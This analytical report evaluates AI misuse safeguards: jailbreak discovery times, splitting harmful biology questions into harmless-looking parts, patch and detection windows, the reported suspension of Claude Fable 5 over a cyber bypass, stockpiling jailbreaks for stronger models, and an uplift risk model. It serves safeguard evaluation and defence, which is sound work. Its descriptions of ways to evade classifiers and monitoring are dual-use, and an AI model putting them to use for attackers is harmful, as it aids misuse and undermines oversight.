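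Suppose a project involves 20 problems, and each needs its own narrow jailbreak that takes ten hours to find. The attacker would need 200 hours. A universal jailbreak that takes 50 hours to find would save 150 of those hours and attract less attention. If the search for each narrow jailbreak carries a 5% risk of losing the account, the chance of solving all 20 problems without losing one is only about 36%.

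Even a broad jailbreak may leave gaps. FAR.AI counted a method as universal if it worked on three quarters of the requests in a domain. An attacker who needed answers to 20 problems, with an independent 75% chance of getting each one, would get all 20 only about 0.3% of the time. In practice, the attacker could reword a request or find the missing information in a textbook, but a novice may not know what is missing.

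The argument is much weaker for someone who already knows most of what they need. A trained biologist stuck on two problems does not need a jailbreak that works across a whole domain. Finding two narrow jailbreaks at ten hours each would take 20 hours, about 2% of a six-month project at 40 hours a week. The main protection in that case is that monitoring may detect the failed attempts before one succeeds.

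An attacker may not need a jailbreak if harmless-looking questions add up to dangerous help. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues tested this with 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models usually refused and weak models got wrong. They compared asking directly, using jailbreaks, and splitting each question into harmless-looking parts whose answers a weak, unprotected model then combined.

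| Model | Correct when asked directly | Correct with the best of four jailbreaks | Correct when the task was split up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Splitting the task had its largest advantage over jailbreaks on GPT-5, which was the hardest to jailbreak. This is worrying for developers who judge their progress by jailbreaks alone, because better defences against jailbreaks may push attackers towards methods that don't need them.

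The experiment is a limited measure of real danger. The researchers kept about 1% of the questions they generated. They treated an answer as correct if several strong models agreed on it, and no expert checked it. Lucky guesses also count as correct, and a multiple-choice answer is much less useful than a working plan. But the weak model alone did little better than guessing, so the gain came from the stronger one.

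In its 2025 report, Anthropic thought that misuse through apparently benign questions was unlikely to give significant uplift, because it had designed its classifiers to block harmful help obtained this way. Brown and colleagues' results don't settle whether Anthropic was right, since the Claude models they tested came out before those classifiers. The researchers suggest looking for patterns across all of a user's conversations, since each request may look harmless on its own.

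In January 2025 a man set off a vehicle bomb outside a hotel in Las Vegas after asking ChatGPT about things like the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The case shows how harmless a real attacker's questions can look, but it is little evidence of uplift, because he could have found such facts with an ordinary search.

The best measure of safeguards depends on the threat model. For a novice who needs sustained help, the time it takes to find a universal jailbreak is a sensible measure. For a small team with its own expertise, evaluators should also measure how long it takes to get one good answer to the hardest question, and how much a patient user can learn without triggering any safeguard.

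### Grading a jailbreak by what it adds

In 2026 Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which treats universality as one consideration among several. It worked on the draft with partner organisations after the dispute over Fable 5, when there was no agreed way for companies and governments to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four axes:

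| Axis | What it measures | Example of a low score | Example of a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have | Other tools already do the same | Expert-level work, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different types of attack |
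| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the method into a working attack | The user has to do much of the work | The model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, kept confidential | Already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely used software or if the developer has no quick fix, but can't lower it.

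A jailbreak that scores zero on capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. Anthropic also lowers the capability gain score if many of the model's answers are wrong and it takes an expert to pick out the good ones. Lost accuracy therefore affects the rating only to the extent that it reduces what the attacker gains.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when by assumption no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the jailbreak would rate CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects the flaw and the capability gain would be zero.

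This is a sensible way to measure the harm that one product adds, but the result depends on which tools the assessor assumes the attacker already has. Suppose two companies' models can both find a certain kind of flaw, and both companies block such requests. If each model's assessor counts the other model, jailbroken, as available, both jailbreaks score zero, even though attackers have the ability only because both models can be jailbroken. If neither assessor counts the other model, both jailbreaks score above zero. FAR.AI estimated that a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 cost about $206, so anyone grading a jailbreak of a better-protected model has to decide whether to count a jailbroken Grok 4.5 as an available tool.

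## How quickly a bypass is detected and closed

A jailbreak is useful to an attacker only while it works, so how much credit safeguards deserve depends partly on how soon the developer notices and blocks it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* describes work to make the system harder to jailbreak, to detect jailbreaks when they occur, and to improve the defences afterwards. Tests of how hard safeguards are to bypass cover only the first of these.

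### From discovery to a lasting fix

The exposure window runs from when somebody finds a working jailbreak until the developer has blocked it and checked that the block holds. In between, somebody uses the jailbreak to do harm, the developer detects it, and staff confirm that it works and decide how serious it is. Patch time is the part of the window from the first use until the developer blocks the method.

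Suppose somebody finds a jailbreak on day 0 and first misuses it on day 10. The developer notices the misuse on day 24, confirms the problem on day 26 and installs a fix on day 30. The patch time, from first misuse to fix, is 20 days, and the developer didn't know about the misuse for the first 14. Halving the time to detect the misuse would save seven days, compared with two days for halving the time to build the fix.

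| Step | What shortens it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery by someone friendly | Bounties, paid testers, government testers | Money, and early access for outsiders |
| Detection | Offline monitoring, stored conversations, watching forums and black markets | Customers' privacy, computing power |
| Confirmation | Staff on call, an agreed severity scale | Staff time spent on false alarms |
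| Patch | Retraining the classifier, restricting access | More harmless requests blocked |
| Check | Attacking the new version with variations of the jailbreak | A delay before the fix reaches the public |

If a friendly tester finds a jailbreak first, the developer may be able to block it before anyone does harm. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes universal jailbreaks that the two government institutes found, including one found with an automated system, and that the company used to improve its defences. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic opened a HackerOne programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of the model and began setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock.

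A developer depends on monitoring to catch jailbreaks that nobody reports. In 2025 Anthropic planned to run its offline classifiers on the traffic from its bounty programme and see how well they identified users who were bypassing the defences. This is a sensible way to measure detection, because the company can learn from participants which of them succeeded. To estimate patch time, an evaluator would also need to know how long after the first successful bypass each warning came.

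Monitoring is much better at catching people who need a lot of help. Suppose a monitor has an independent 10% chance of flagging each jailbroken conversation. An attacker who needs 60 conversations has about a 0.2% chance of finishing without being flagged, while one who needs two has an 81% chance. In practice, the first attacker's chances are better, because a jailbreak that evades the monitor once will probably evade it again. Flagging a conversation also doesn't stop the attacker until somebody acts on the flag.

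Investigators need stored conversations to trace a jailbreak back to its first use. If a developer keeps records for 30 days and notices a jailbreak after 14 days, it can look for everyone who used the method. If it notices after 45 days, the records from the first 15 days are gone. Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 overrode earlier contracts under which it kept no customer data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic admitted that the rule carried "real costs" with customers.

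Anthropic introduced new safeguards for businesses when it released Fable 5.1 in September 2026. According to Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the company claimed that these could protect customers as well as zero retention does while still letting it police misuse. An evaluator would need to know what investigators can still look up under these safeguards before assuming that detection is as fast as before.

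Banning a user for using a jailbreak doesn't stop it from working for everyone else. Bans are more effective against someone who has stolen a vetted customer's credentials, which are harder to replace than an ordinary account. A mistaken ban also harms an innocent user more than a mistakenly blocked request does, so a developer has reason to wait for stronger evidence before banning anyone, which gives a real attacker more time.

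### How fast a classifier can learn a new jailbreak

For its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic measured how quickly and how well it could retrain a classifier. It used an approach from *Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues on blocking jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. A language model writes many variations of a reported jailbreak, and the developer trains the classifier on them so that it recognises more than the exact prompts that were reported.

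Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from its first large test of the classifiers into an earlier and a later half, then trained a classifier on variations of the earlier prompts and tested it on the later ones. Retraining cut the attacks' success rate from 11% to 0.53%. If attempts were independent, an attacker who needed about 10 tries for a two in three chance of success before retraining would need about 200 afterward.

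Splitting the prompts by date imitates a real response, in which the developer knows only about past attacks. But both halves came from the same test, and people who find a promising method tend to keep refining it, so many of the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones. The result is good evidence that Anthropic can block variations of a known jailbreak, but weaker evidence that it can block a new kind. Anthropic expected some future methods to get around this kind of retraining entirely.

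Creating the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although putting it into service could add days. Anthropic allowed more time in its response plan. It estimated that it could often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that attacks exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to address because they could require a new kind of defence. These figures exclude the time before the company learns of the jailbreak.

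Retraining also made the classifier block more harmless requests. On a set of graduate-level biology questions, the share it wrongly blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Ordinary users ask far fewer questions of this kind, so most would notice a smaller change, but working biologists might notice a larger one. If ten patches in a row each had the same effect, the classifier would block more than half of the questions. Anthropic thought it could prevent much of this by adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data.

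Correcting an overly strict classifier can take much longer than creating one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of rewriting the rules that the company's biology classifier learns from, consulting experts, producing new training data and retraining. Anthropic then had to check that the classifier still generally caught dangerous requests. A developer in a hurry can therefore block a jailbreak within days but leave harmless users with wrongly blocked requests for weeks.

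### How much of the time a jailbreak is available

The share of time that attackers have a working jailbreak is roughly how often new ones appear multiplied by how long each one lasts. If a new public universal jailbreak appears every 30 days and the developer blocks each one in three days, one is available 10% of the time. If blocking takes ten days, one is available a third of the time.

In its 2025 report, Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. The safeguards had just been introduced, so this was a forecast based on its testing and speed of response. It added that if jailbreaks were available far more often, it would very probably notice and could consider more costly measures.

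Even at the top of that range, intermittent access would slow an attacker who needs sustained help. Suppose a project requires 60 rounds of advice, each depending on laboratory work done since the last, and the attacker can get one round on each day that a jailbreak is available. The project would take 60 days if a jailbreak were always available, but 300 to 600 days if one were available only one day in every five to ten. With the same intermittent access, an attacker who needs only two answers would probably wait less than two weeks.

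The forecast covers only jailbreaks that anyone can find with an internet search. Anthropic considered a private universal jailbreak unlikely to matter, because an attacker would have to find it well before bounty hunters and everyone else searching for one. It also thought a black-market seller would need a small group of buyers who all kept the secret.

Safeguards can also fail without a jailbreak. If Anthropic's output classifiers stop running and the model keeps answering harmful requests, the company treats the period as similar to, but worse than, one in which a universal jailbreak is available. It expected such failures to be rare. An attacker would need no special skill to benefit, so an estimate of exposure should include these failures.

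### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. In the month before, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. The US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's teams had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total without finding a universal jailbreak. A bounty programme lasting more than 1,000 hours had also found none, according to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*. A person close to the company said the government had tested the model and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald.

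Claude Fable 5's safeguards were already strict. When a classifier blocked a request, the system passed it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, but it happened much more often in some kinds of work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent evaluators who couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused their prompts or passed them to Opus. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

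Claims of a bypass appeared within days. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that Anthropic said it was not a real one. The suspension resulted from a separate claim by researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, about software vulnerabilities and a single piece of exploit code.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. Amazon took its concerns to senior officials on Thursday 11 June. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model* cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If these accounts are right, Anthropic knew about the jailbreak within about two days of release, because a friendly company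 chose to report it.

The next day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said that in a 1 p.m. call, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not explain the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

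The letter required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. Since the company couldn't verify nationality, it shut out everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented.

### Whether a narrow bypass justified withdrawal

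Officials said the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). They also reasoned that if US researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. A senior White House official told Politico that the export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called the jailbreak minor and refused to fix it.

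Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the decision to officials' concern about access from China. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method, but Semafor could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised the matter with it and that it blocks access from inside China. Nobody has published enough to check the suspicion, but if it was correct, the first misuse came no more than three days after release and before Anthropic had detected it.

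The government's best argument is about timing. Two or three days after somebody finds a jailbreak, nobody can be sure how far it reaches, and a developer can restore access later but can't undo an attack. On this reasoning, a short withdrawal while experts investigate would be defensible even if the jailbreak proved harmless.

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It argued that every company's safeguards are vulnerable to such jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order and confirmed that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things.

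Over the next two weeks, Anthropic examined the evidence with the government and Amazon. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The jailbreak therefore gave attackers almost nothing that other products didn't already offer, which would put it at or near the bottom of the severity scale that Anthropic later proposed.

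Anthropic's account of the jailbreak changed. On 12 June it described the findings as minor and previously known vulnerabilities, and didn't mention exploit code. On 30 June it acknowledged the single exploit demonstration. The change doesn't undermine Anthropic's main conclusion, since weaker models could write the same code, but it shows why an outside party should help confirm how serious a jailbreak is. CAISI tested both the original and the revised safeguards, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

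At Anthropic's request, Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and advises the Commerce Department on information systems, read the research paper describing the bypass. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she called the order misguided and denied that there had been a bypass. She thought the model had done ordinary defensive work, and that any attempt to prevent such work would make the model worse at helping people secure their software. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it.

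Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that Fable 5 was not uniquely good at finding vulnerabilities. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the restrictions did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar abilities. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the paper, so the other signatories were relying on their general experience with these models. Their judgement that the abilities were widely available is consistent with Anthropic's test results.

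Some critics objected to the process more than to the decision. Senator Mark Warner accepted that the government might sometimes need to restrict exports of advanced models, but wanted it to do so through clear and consistent rules. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not conducted a review and that the law didn't require one.

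On the evidence Anthropic published by 30 June, withdrawing Fable 5 prevented very little harm from this jailbreak. The comparison with weaker models was in principle a quick test, and officials and the company might have avoided most of the disruption by running it together on the first day. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users already had the abilities that officials feared the jailbreak would unlock. A bypass of Fable 5's safeguards is therefore a weak reason to restrict Mythos 5, although concern about foreign access might have been a stronger one.

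### The fix and its side effects

Skye Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that Anthropic temporarily sent certain risky prompts to a weaker model. The company then worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. By Anthropic's own measurement, the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says that in the remaining cases, the model may give information too general to help an attacker.

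The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic didn't announce when the new classifier was ready, so the 18 days between the order and the end of the controls are an upper limit on the time it needed to build, test and agree the fix. Negotiations probably took up part of that time. Withdrawing Fable 5 had already stopped every possible jailbreak of it within hours, but it also blocked every harmless request.

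The new classifier's 99% figure applies to one technique and is little evidence of how well it would block a different one. Anthropic's earlier experiment suggests that variations of the old method would be easier to block than a new idea. The fix also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic lists debugging and fixing simple bugs as benign uses, so by its own standards these blocks are mistakes, which it accepts in order to catch more attacks.

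Moussouris had predicted this result. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she objects that defensive work now falls back to a weaker model, and that most organisations needing help will never qualify for Mythos 5. She adds that attackers can turn to other models, including foreign and open-weight ones. Her argument is strongest for a jailbreak like this one, which gave attackers nothing new, and weaker for abilities that only the most advanced models have, because an attacker blocked by Fable 5 couldn't find them elsewhere.

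The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included informing the government of malicious activity, according to the letter lifting the controls, which the Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman saw. Anthropic also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and let them test new safeguards independently. If these arrangements work, the government and Anthropic should start from the same evidence the next time they disagree about how serious a jailbreak is.

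### Harm before the patch

The value of a patch depends on how fast the attacker can use the model's help. Cyberattacks may be too fast for the response times that Anthropic planned for biology. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to complete AISI's Zero Energy test with its cyber safeguards off. If an attacker had a jailbreak that preserved this ability, the model could finish a comparable attack before a developer completed even a one-day response. A real attack would probably be slower, because several conditions made the test easier and jailbreaks may reduce performance more on long tasks.

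Some harm can continue after a developer closes a bypass. If the model has written working exploit code, the attacker can keep using it until the owners of the vulnerable software fix the flaw. A developer with stored conversations can work out what the model produced and warn those owners. A developer responding to a cyber jailbreak should therefore investigate what happened as well as block the method.

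### Saving a jailbreak for a stronger model

An attacker who expects a developer to block a jailbreak soon after its first use has a reason to save it until it would be most valuable. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog post, compares this to stockpiling zero-days, software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about. If attackers do this, the jailbreaks people see today may be weaker than the ones attackers are saving, and safeguards may look stronger than they are.

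The post's simple model has two quantities. The half-life *h* is the number of months after which an unused jailbreak has a 50% chance of still working. It could stop working because someone else reports it, the developer improves its classifiers, or the method doesn't carry over to a new model. The doubling time *τ* is how many months it takes for AI capability to double, and the post assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to the value of misuse. If using the jailbreak today is worth 1, the expected value of waiting *Δ* months is

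U(*Δ*) = 2^(−*Δ*/*h*) × (1 + *Δ*/*τ*)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is its value if it does. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to wait, *Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if that is negative, where *h* is the jailbreak's half-life and *τ* is the doubling time. The post uses a doubling time of 4.3 months, based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, so waiting is worthwhile if the half-life is longer than about three months.

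| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | – | 1 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

The half-life of a bypass is the hardest number to estimate. Ablon and Bogart put the median survival of a software zero-day at about five years. Jailbreaks may last much less time, because developers keep retraining their classifiers and each new model changes what works. FAR.AI's comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 gives only mixed support for this, since the update strengthened some safeguards and weakened others.

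The post makes a theoretical argument and has no data on whether anyone is stockpiling jailbreaks. Its author thinks it's reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are, and also expects that skilled attackers who find today's models too weak will start looking for jailbreaks later. The model doesn't account for attackers with urgent goals, who lose out by waiting, and a criminal who can make money today may not want to risk holding off until next year. It also treats a jailbreak as single-use, which fits a quick cyberattack better than a long biology project. A novice who needs help for months would gain much less from saving a jailbreak that the developer would block within days of its first use.

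Faster patching limits what an attacker gets from each jailbreak, but it also gives the attacker a reason to save jailbreaks for the most capable model, because each one may work for only a day or two once it is used. The developer can't retrain its classifier on a jailbreak that nobody has used or reported, so it can block a saved one only through general improvements or by happening to find the same method. Monitoring therefore needs to be at full strength on the day a more capable model becomes available, when a saved jailbreak would be most useful and the developer knows least about how people misuse the new model.

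## Turning the measurements into a risk estimate

Capability tests produce a score, safeguard tests produce a figure in hours or dollars, and the time to patch a jailbreak is measured in days. To decide on a release, a developer has to turn these different measurements into an estimate of harm. Google DeepMind wrote in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that testers could already measure how hard it was to reach a dangerous capability, but that researchers had yet to work out how that related to overall risk.

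Later in 2025, Clymer and colleagues proposed a method they call an uplift model. They treat safeguards as a delay. An attacker can still get help from a protected AI model, but it takes longer, and some attackers will give up before they get enough. The result therefore depends on attackers' patience as well as the strength of the safeguards.

### The inputs and the equations

An attempt, in this scheme, is a novice spending more than two weeks on one particular route to harm. The developer needs seven inputs.

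| Symbol | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Average damage from a successful attempt, in deaths or money | Experts on the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | How the time that attackers invest is distributed | Experts on the threat |
| *p*_none(*t*) | Chance of success after investing time *t*, without the AI model | Experts on the threat |
| *p*_pre(*t*) | The same chance with the helpful-only model | Experts, using capability tests |
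| *Q* | Requests per week that an attacker would make to the helpful-only model | Experts, using capability tests |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time it takes to get past the safeguards for *r* requests | The safeguard test |

The yearly risk without the AI model, the yearly risk with the protected model, and the uplift are:

*R*_none = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_none(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

*R*_post = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*_post(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

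*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none

For each possible length of time, the integral multiplies the share of attackers who spend that long trying by their chance of success, then adds up the results. Multiplying this sum by the number of attempts per year and the damage per success gives the expected damage per year.

In the paper, the first equation uses the helpful-only curve, *p*_pre, where it should use *p*_none. This must be a mistake, because Clymer and colleagues define *R*_none as the risk when the model is not deployed. As printed, the equation would usually give a negative uplift, which would imply that releasing a dangerous model behind safeguards prevents attacks.

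Nobody can measure *p*_post, the chance of success with the protected model, directly. The researchers derive it from the helpful-only curve:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*)

Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers from the helpful-only model and makes two requests a week, which takes 20/2 = 10 weeks. If getting past the safeguards for those 20 requests takes another 15 weeks, the attacker needs 25 weeks to reach the same chance of success, so that point on the curve moves 15 weeks to the right.

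### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, and *D* is 1, so the risk is the expected number of successful attacks. To have a 5% chance of success, an attacker must work for 30 weeks without AI, 10 weeks with the helpful-only model, or 25 weeks with the protected model. An attacker who stops earlier has no chance.

The time attackers invest follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, so many give up early and a few persist for a long time. The example ignores the two-week minimum. The share who last at least *t* weeks is e^(−*t*/10), which is about 5% for 30 weeks, 37% for 10 weeks and 8% for 25 weeks. Without AI, the expected number of successes is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 a year. The table repeats the calculation for less patient and more patient attackers.

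| Mean time invested | Successes without AI | With the helpful-only model | With safeguards | Uplift, helpful-only | Uplift with safeguards | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.66 | 0.02 | 97% |
| 10 weeks | 0.25 | 1.84 | 0.41 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 90% |
| 50 weeks | 2.74 | 4.09 | 3.03 | 1.35 | 0.29 | 79% |

At a mean of 10 weeks, an evaluator who assumes the safeguards have been bypassed reports an uplift of 1.59 successful attacks a year, and one who credits the safeguards reports 0.16. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes the first approach, estimating the risk as if attackers already have access to the AI capabilities in question.

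The same safeguards remove less of the uplift when attackers are more patient. They add back 15 of the 20 weeks that the helpful-only model saves, and that delay matters most for attackers who would give up during it. The helpful-only uplift is also lower at 50 weeks of patience than at 10, because many very patient attackers would have succeeded without AI.

The equations can also give a nonsensical negative uplift. If getting past the safeguards took 30 weeks, the route through the protected model would take 40 weeks, compared with 30 weeks without AI. The expected number of successes would fall to 0.09, and uplift would be −0.16. An attacker can always ignore the AI model, so the evaluator should use whichever of *p*_none and *p*_post is higher at each point, which keeps uplift from falling below zero. Some attackers might waste months on a model that never helps them, but a cautious estimate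 shouldn't assume they will.

### How the evasion time affects the result

Fifteen weeks of evasion is about 600 hours at 40 hours a week. In Anthropic's public challenge, the four people who answered every question needed about 50 hours on average. If 50 hours were enough in the example, an attacker would need 11.25 weeks instead of 25, and the safeguards would remove only about 14% of the uplift. Counting the time of everyone who failed, at an assumed ten hours each, raises the estimate to 850 hours. At that figure, the attacker would need just over 31 weeks and would do better without the AI model, so uplift would be zero.

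An average evasion time can also be badly misleading. Clymer and colleagues define *E*(*r*) as a random variable, so some attackers can get through much faster than others. Suppose half of the attackers copy a free jailbreak and spend no time on evasion, while the other half need 30 weeks and so don't use the model. The average is still 15 weeks. But the first half get all of the helpful-only uplift and the second half get none, so the total is 0.80, about five times the 0.16 calculated from the average.

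Where testers find no universal jailbreak, as with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, the evaluator has only a lower limit for *E*(*r*), so the uplift calculated from it is an upper limit on the risk. FAR.AI's limits are in dollars, but the uplift model doesn't include money. A novice paid $25 an hour would have to work about 14 weeks to earn $14,200, but one with enough savings could spend it in a day.

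Overestimating the number of requests has the same effect as overestimating the evasion time. Clymer and colleagues recommend setting *Q* at an upper bound, which is cautious in their test of patching because it lets testers get more answers before each fix. In the equation for *p*_post, however, a higher *Q* means that the attacker has to get more requests past the safeguards to make the same progress. If each request takes 0.75 weeks to get through and the attacker in the example needs 10 answers, the protected route takes 17.5 weeks, and uplift is 0.62 instead of 0.16. An evaluator should therefore use a low estimate of *Q* in this equation and a high one in the patching test.

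### When a bypass is open for part of the year

Suppose everyone has a free universal jailbreak for one month of each year, and it makes the protected model as useful as the helpful-only one. Weighting the two uplifts by time gives 11/12 × 0.16 + 1/12 × 1.59 = 0.28 successful attacks a year. If the jailbreak is available for six months of each year, the result is 0.88.

These averages are a little too low because they leave out people who are already partway through an attempt and can speed up when the jailbreak appears. If the evasion time is spread evenly over a project, including them raises the figures to about 0.31 and 0.97. If every attacker could predict the one-month opening and time an attempt to use it, uplift would reach about 0.54.

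Anthropic forecast in 2025 that strong public jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. If those days were scattered evenly through the year, uplift in the example would be between 0.32 and 0.48, two to three times what it would be with safeguards that never fail.

### The simulation of a sudden failure

Clymer and colleagues also use the uplift model to estimate how long a developer has to react if the safeguards suddenly fail. In their simulation, novices begin attempts at random times. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the deployed AI model behaves like the helpful-only version. The researchers run the simulation many times and record how the annualised risk changes.

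With the example settings, the risk took three months to pass the developer's threshold. The risk rises gradually because a novice who gets a working jailbreak today still has weeks of work to do. The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within one month of identifying the growing risk, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access. In this simulation, the developer therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak and still act in time. The one-month period is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

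The three-month delay depends on the settings. In the invented example, a week of work with a jailbreak achieves as much as 2.5 weeks without one. For the first ten weeks, an attempt that ends *t* weeks after the jailbreak appears can succeed only if it lasted at least 25 − 1.5*t* weeks. The yearly rate of success is 5 × e^(−(25 − 1.5*t*)/10). Subtracting 0.25 gives the uplift, which rises from 0.16 to 1.59 over those ten weeks.

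| Developer's threshold for yearly uplift | Time until the risk passes it |
|---|---|
| 0.3 successful attacks | 1.9 weeks |
| 0.5 | 4.0 weeks |
| 1.0 | 7.4 weeks |

A one-month response would come in time for the highest threshold, slightly late for the middle one and much too late for the lowest. A developer whose estimated risk is already close to its threshold has little time to react, even if that estimate is accurate.

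The calculation also depends on when the harm is assumed to happen. The paper's pseudo-code and the table both count a success on the day the attempt ends, but a real attacker would probably strike as soon as the work was done. People in the middle of an attempt would then be finishing 2.5 times as fast from the first day, so uplift would immediately jump to about 0.78 and pass the two lower thresholds.

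The pseudo-code may contain a mistake that has the opposite effect. After the jailbreak, it adds the attacker's earlier chance of success to a new figure that seems to include it already. If a novice had a 2% chance before the jailbreak and further work with it raised that to 3%, the pseudo-code would give 5%. If the published simulation used the same formula, it overstated the risk after the jailbreak, and the true delay would be longer than three months.

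The first of the three assumptions in Clymer and colleagues' simulation is that a model with failed safeguards is as useful as the helpful-only version. Given the losses that Zhu and colleagues measured, this is slightly cautious for the strongest models and more cautious for weaker ones.

They also assume that how quickly an attacker makes further progress depends only on the attacker's current chance of success and on which version of the AI model is available. This is less cautious, because a novice who has done everything except one step that the model refuses to help with has a low chance of success but might finish in a day with a jailbreak.

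The third assumption is that the jailbreak doesn't change how often people make attempts or when they start. A widely publicized jailbreak might attract people who would never have tried otherwise.

### What the uplift model leaves out

The main uplift model relies on similar simplifications. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of its assumptions are false but think a developer can make all of them conservative. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and advise caution when a conclusion is sensitive to the model's details.

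One assumption is that the number of attempts each year is fixed, but an AI model that makes an attack easier may encourage more people to try. If the protected model in the example raised the number of attempts from 100 to 150, expected successes would rise from 0.41 to 0.62 and uplift from 0.16 to 0.37, with no change to the safeguards.

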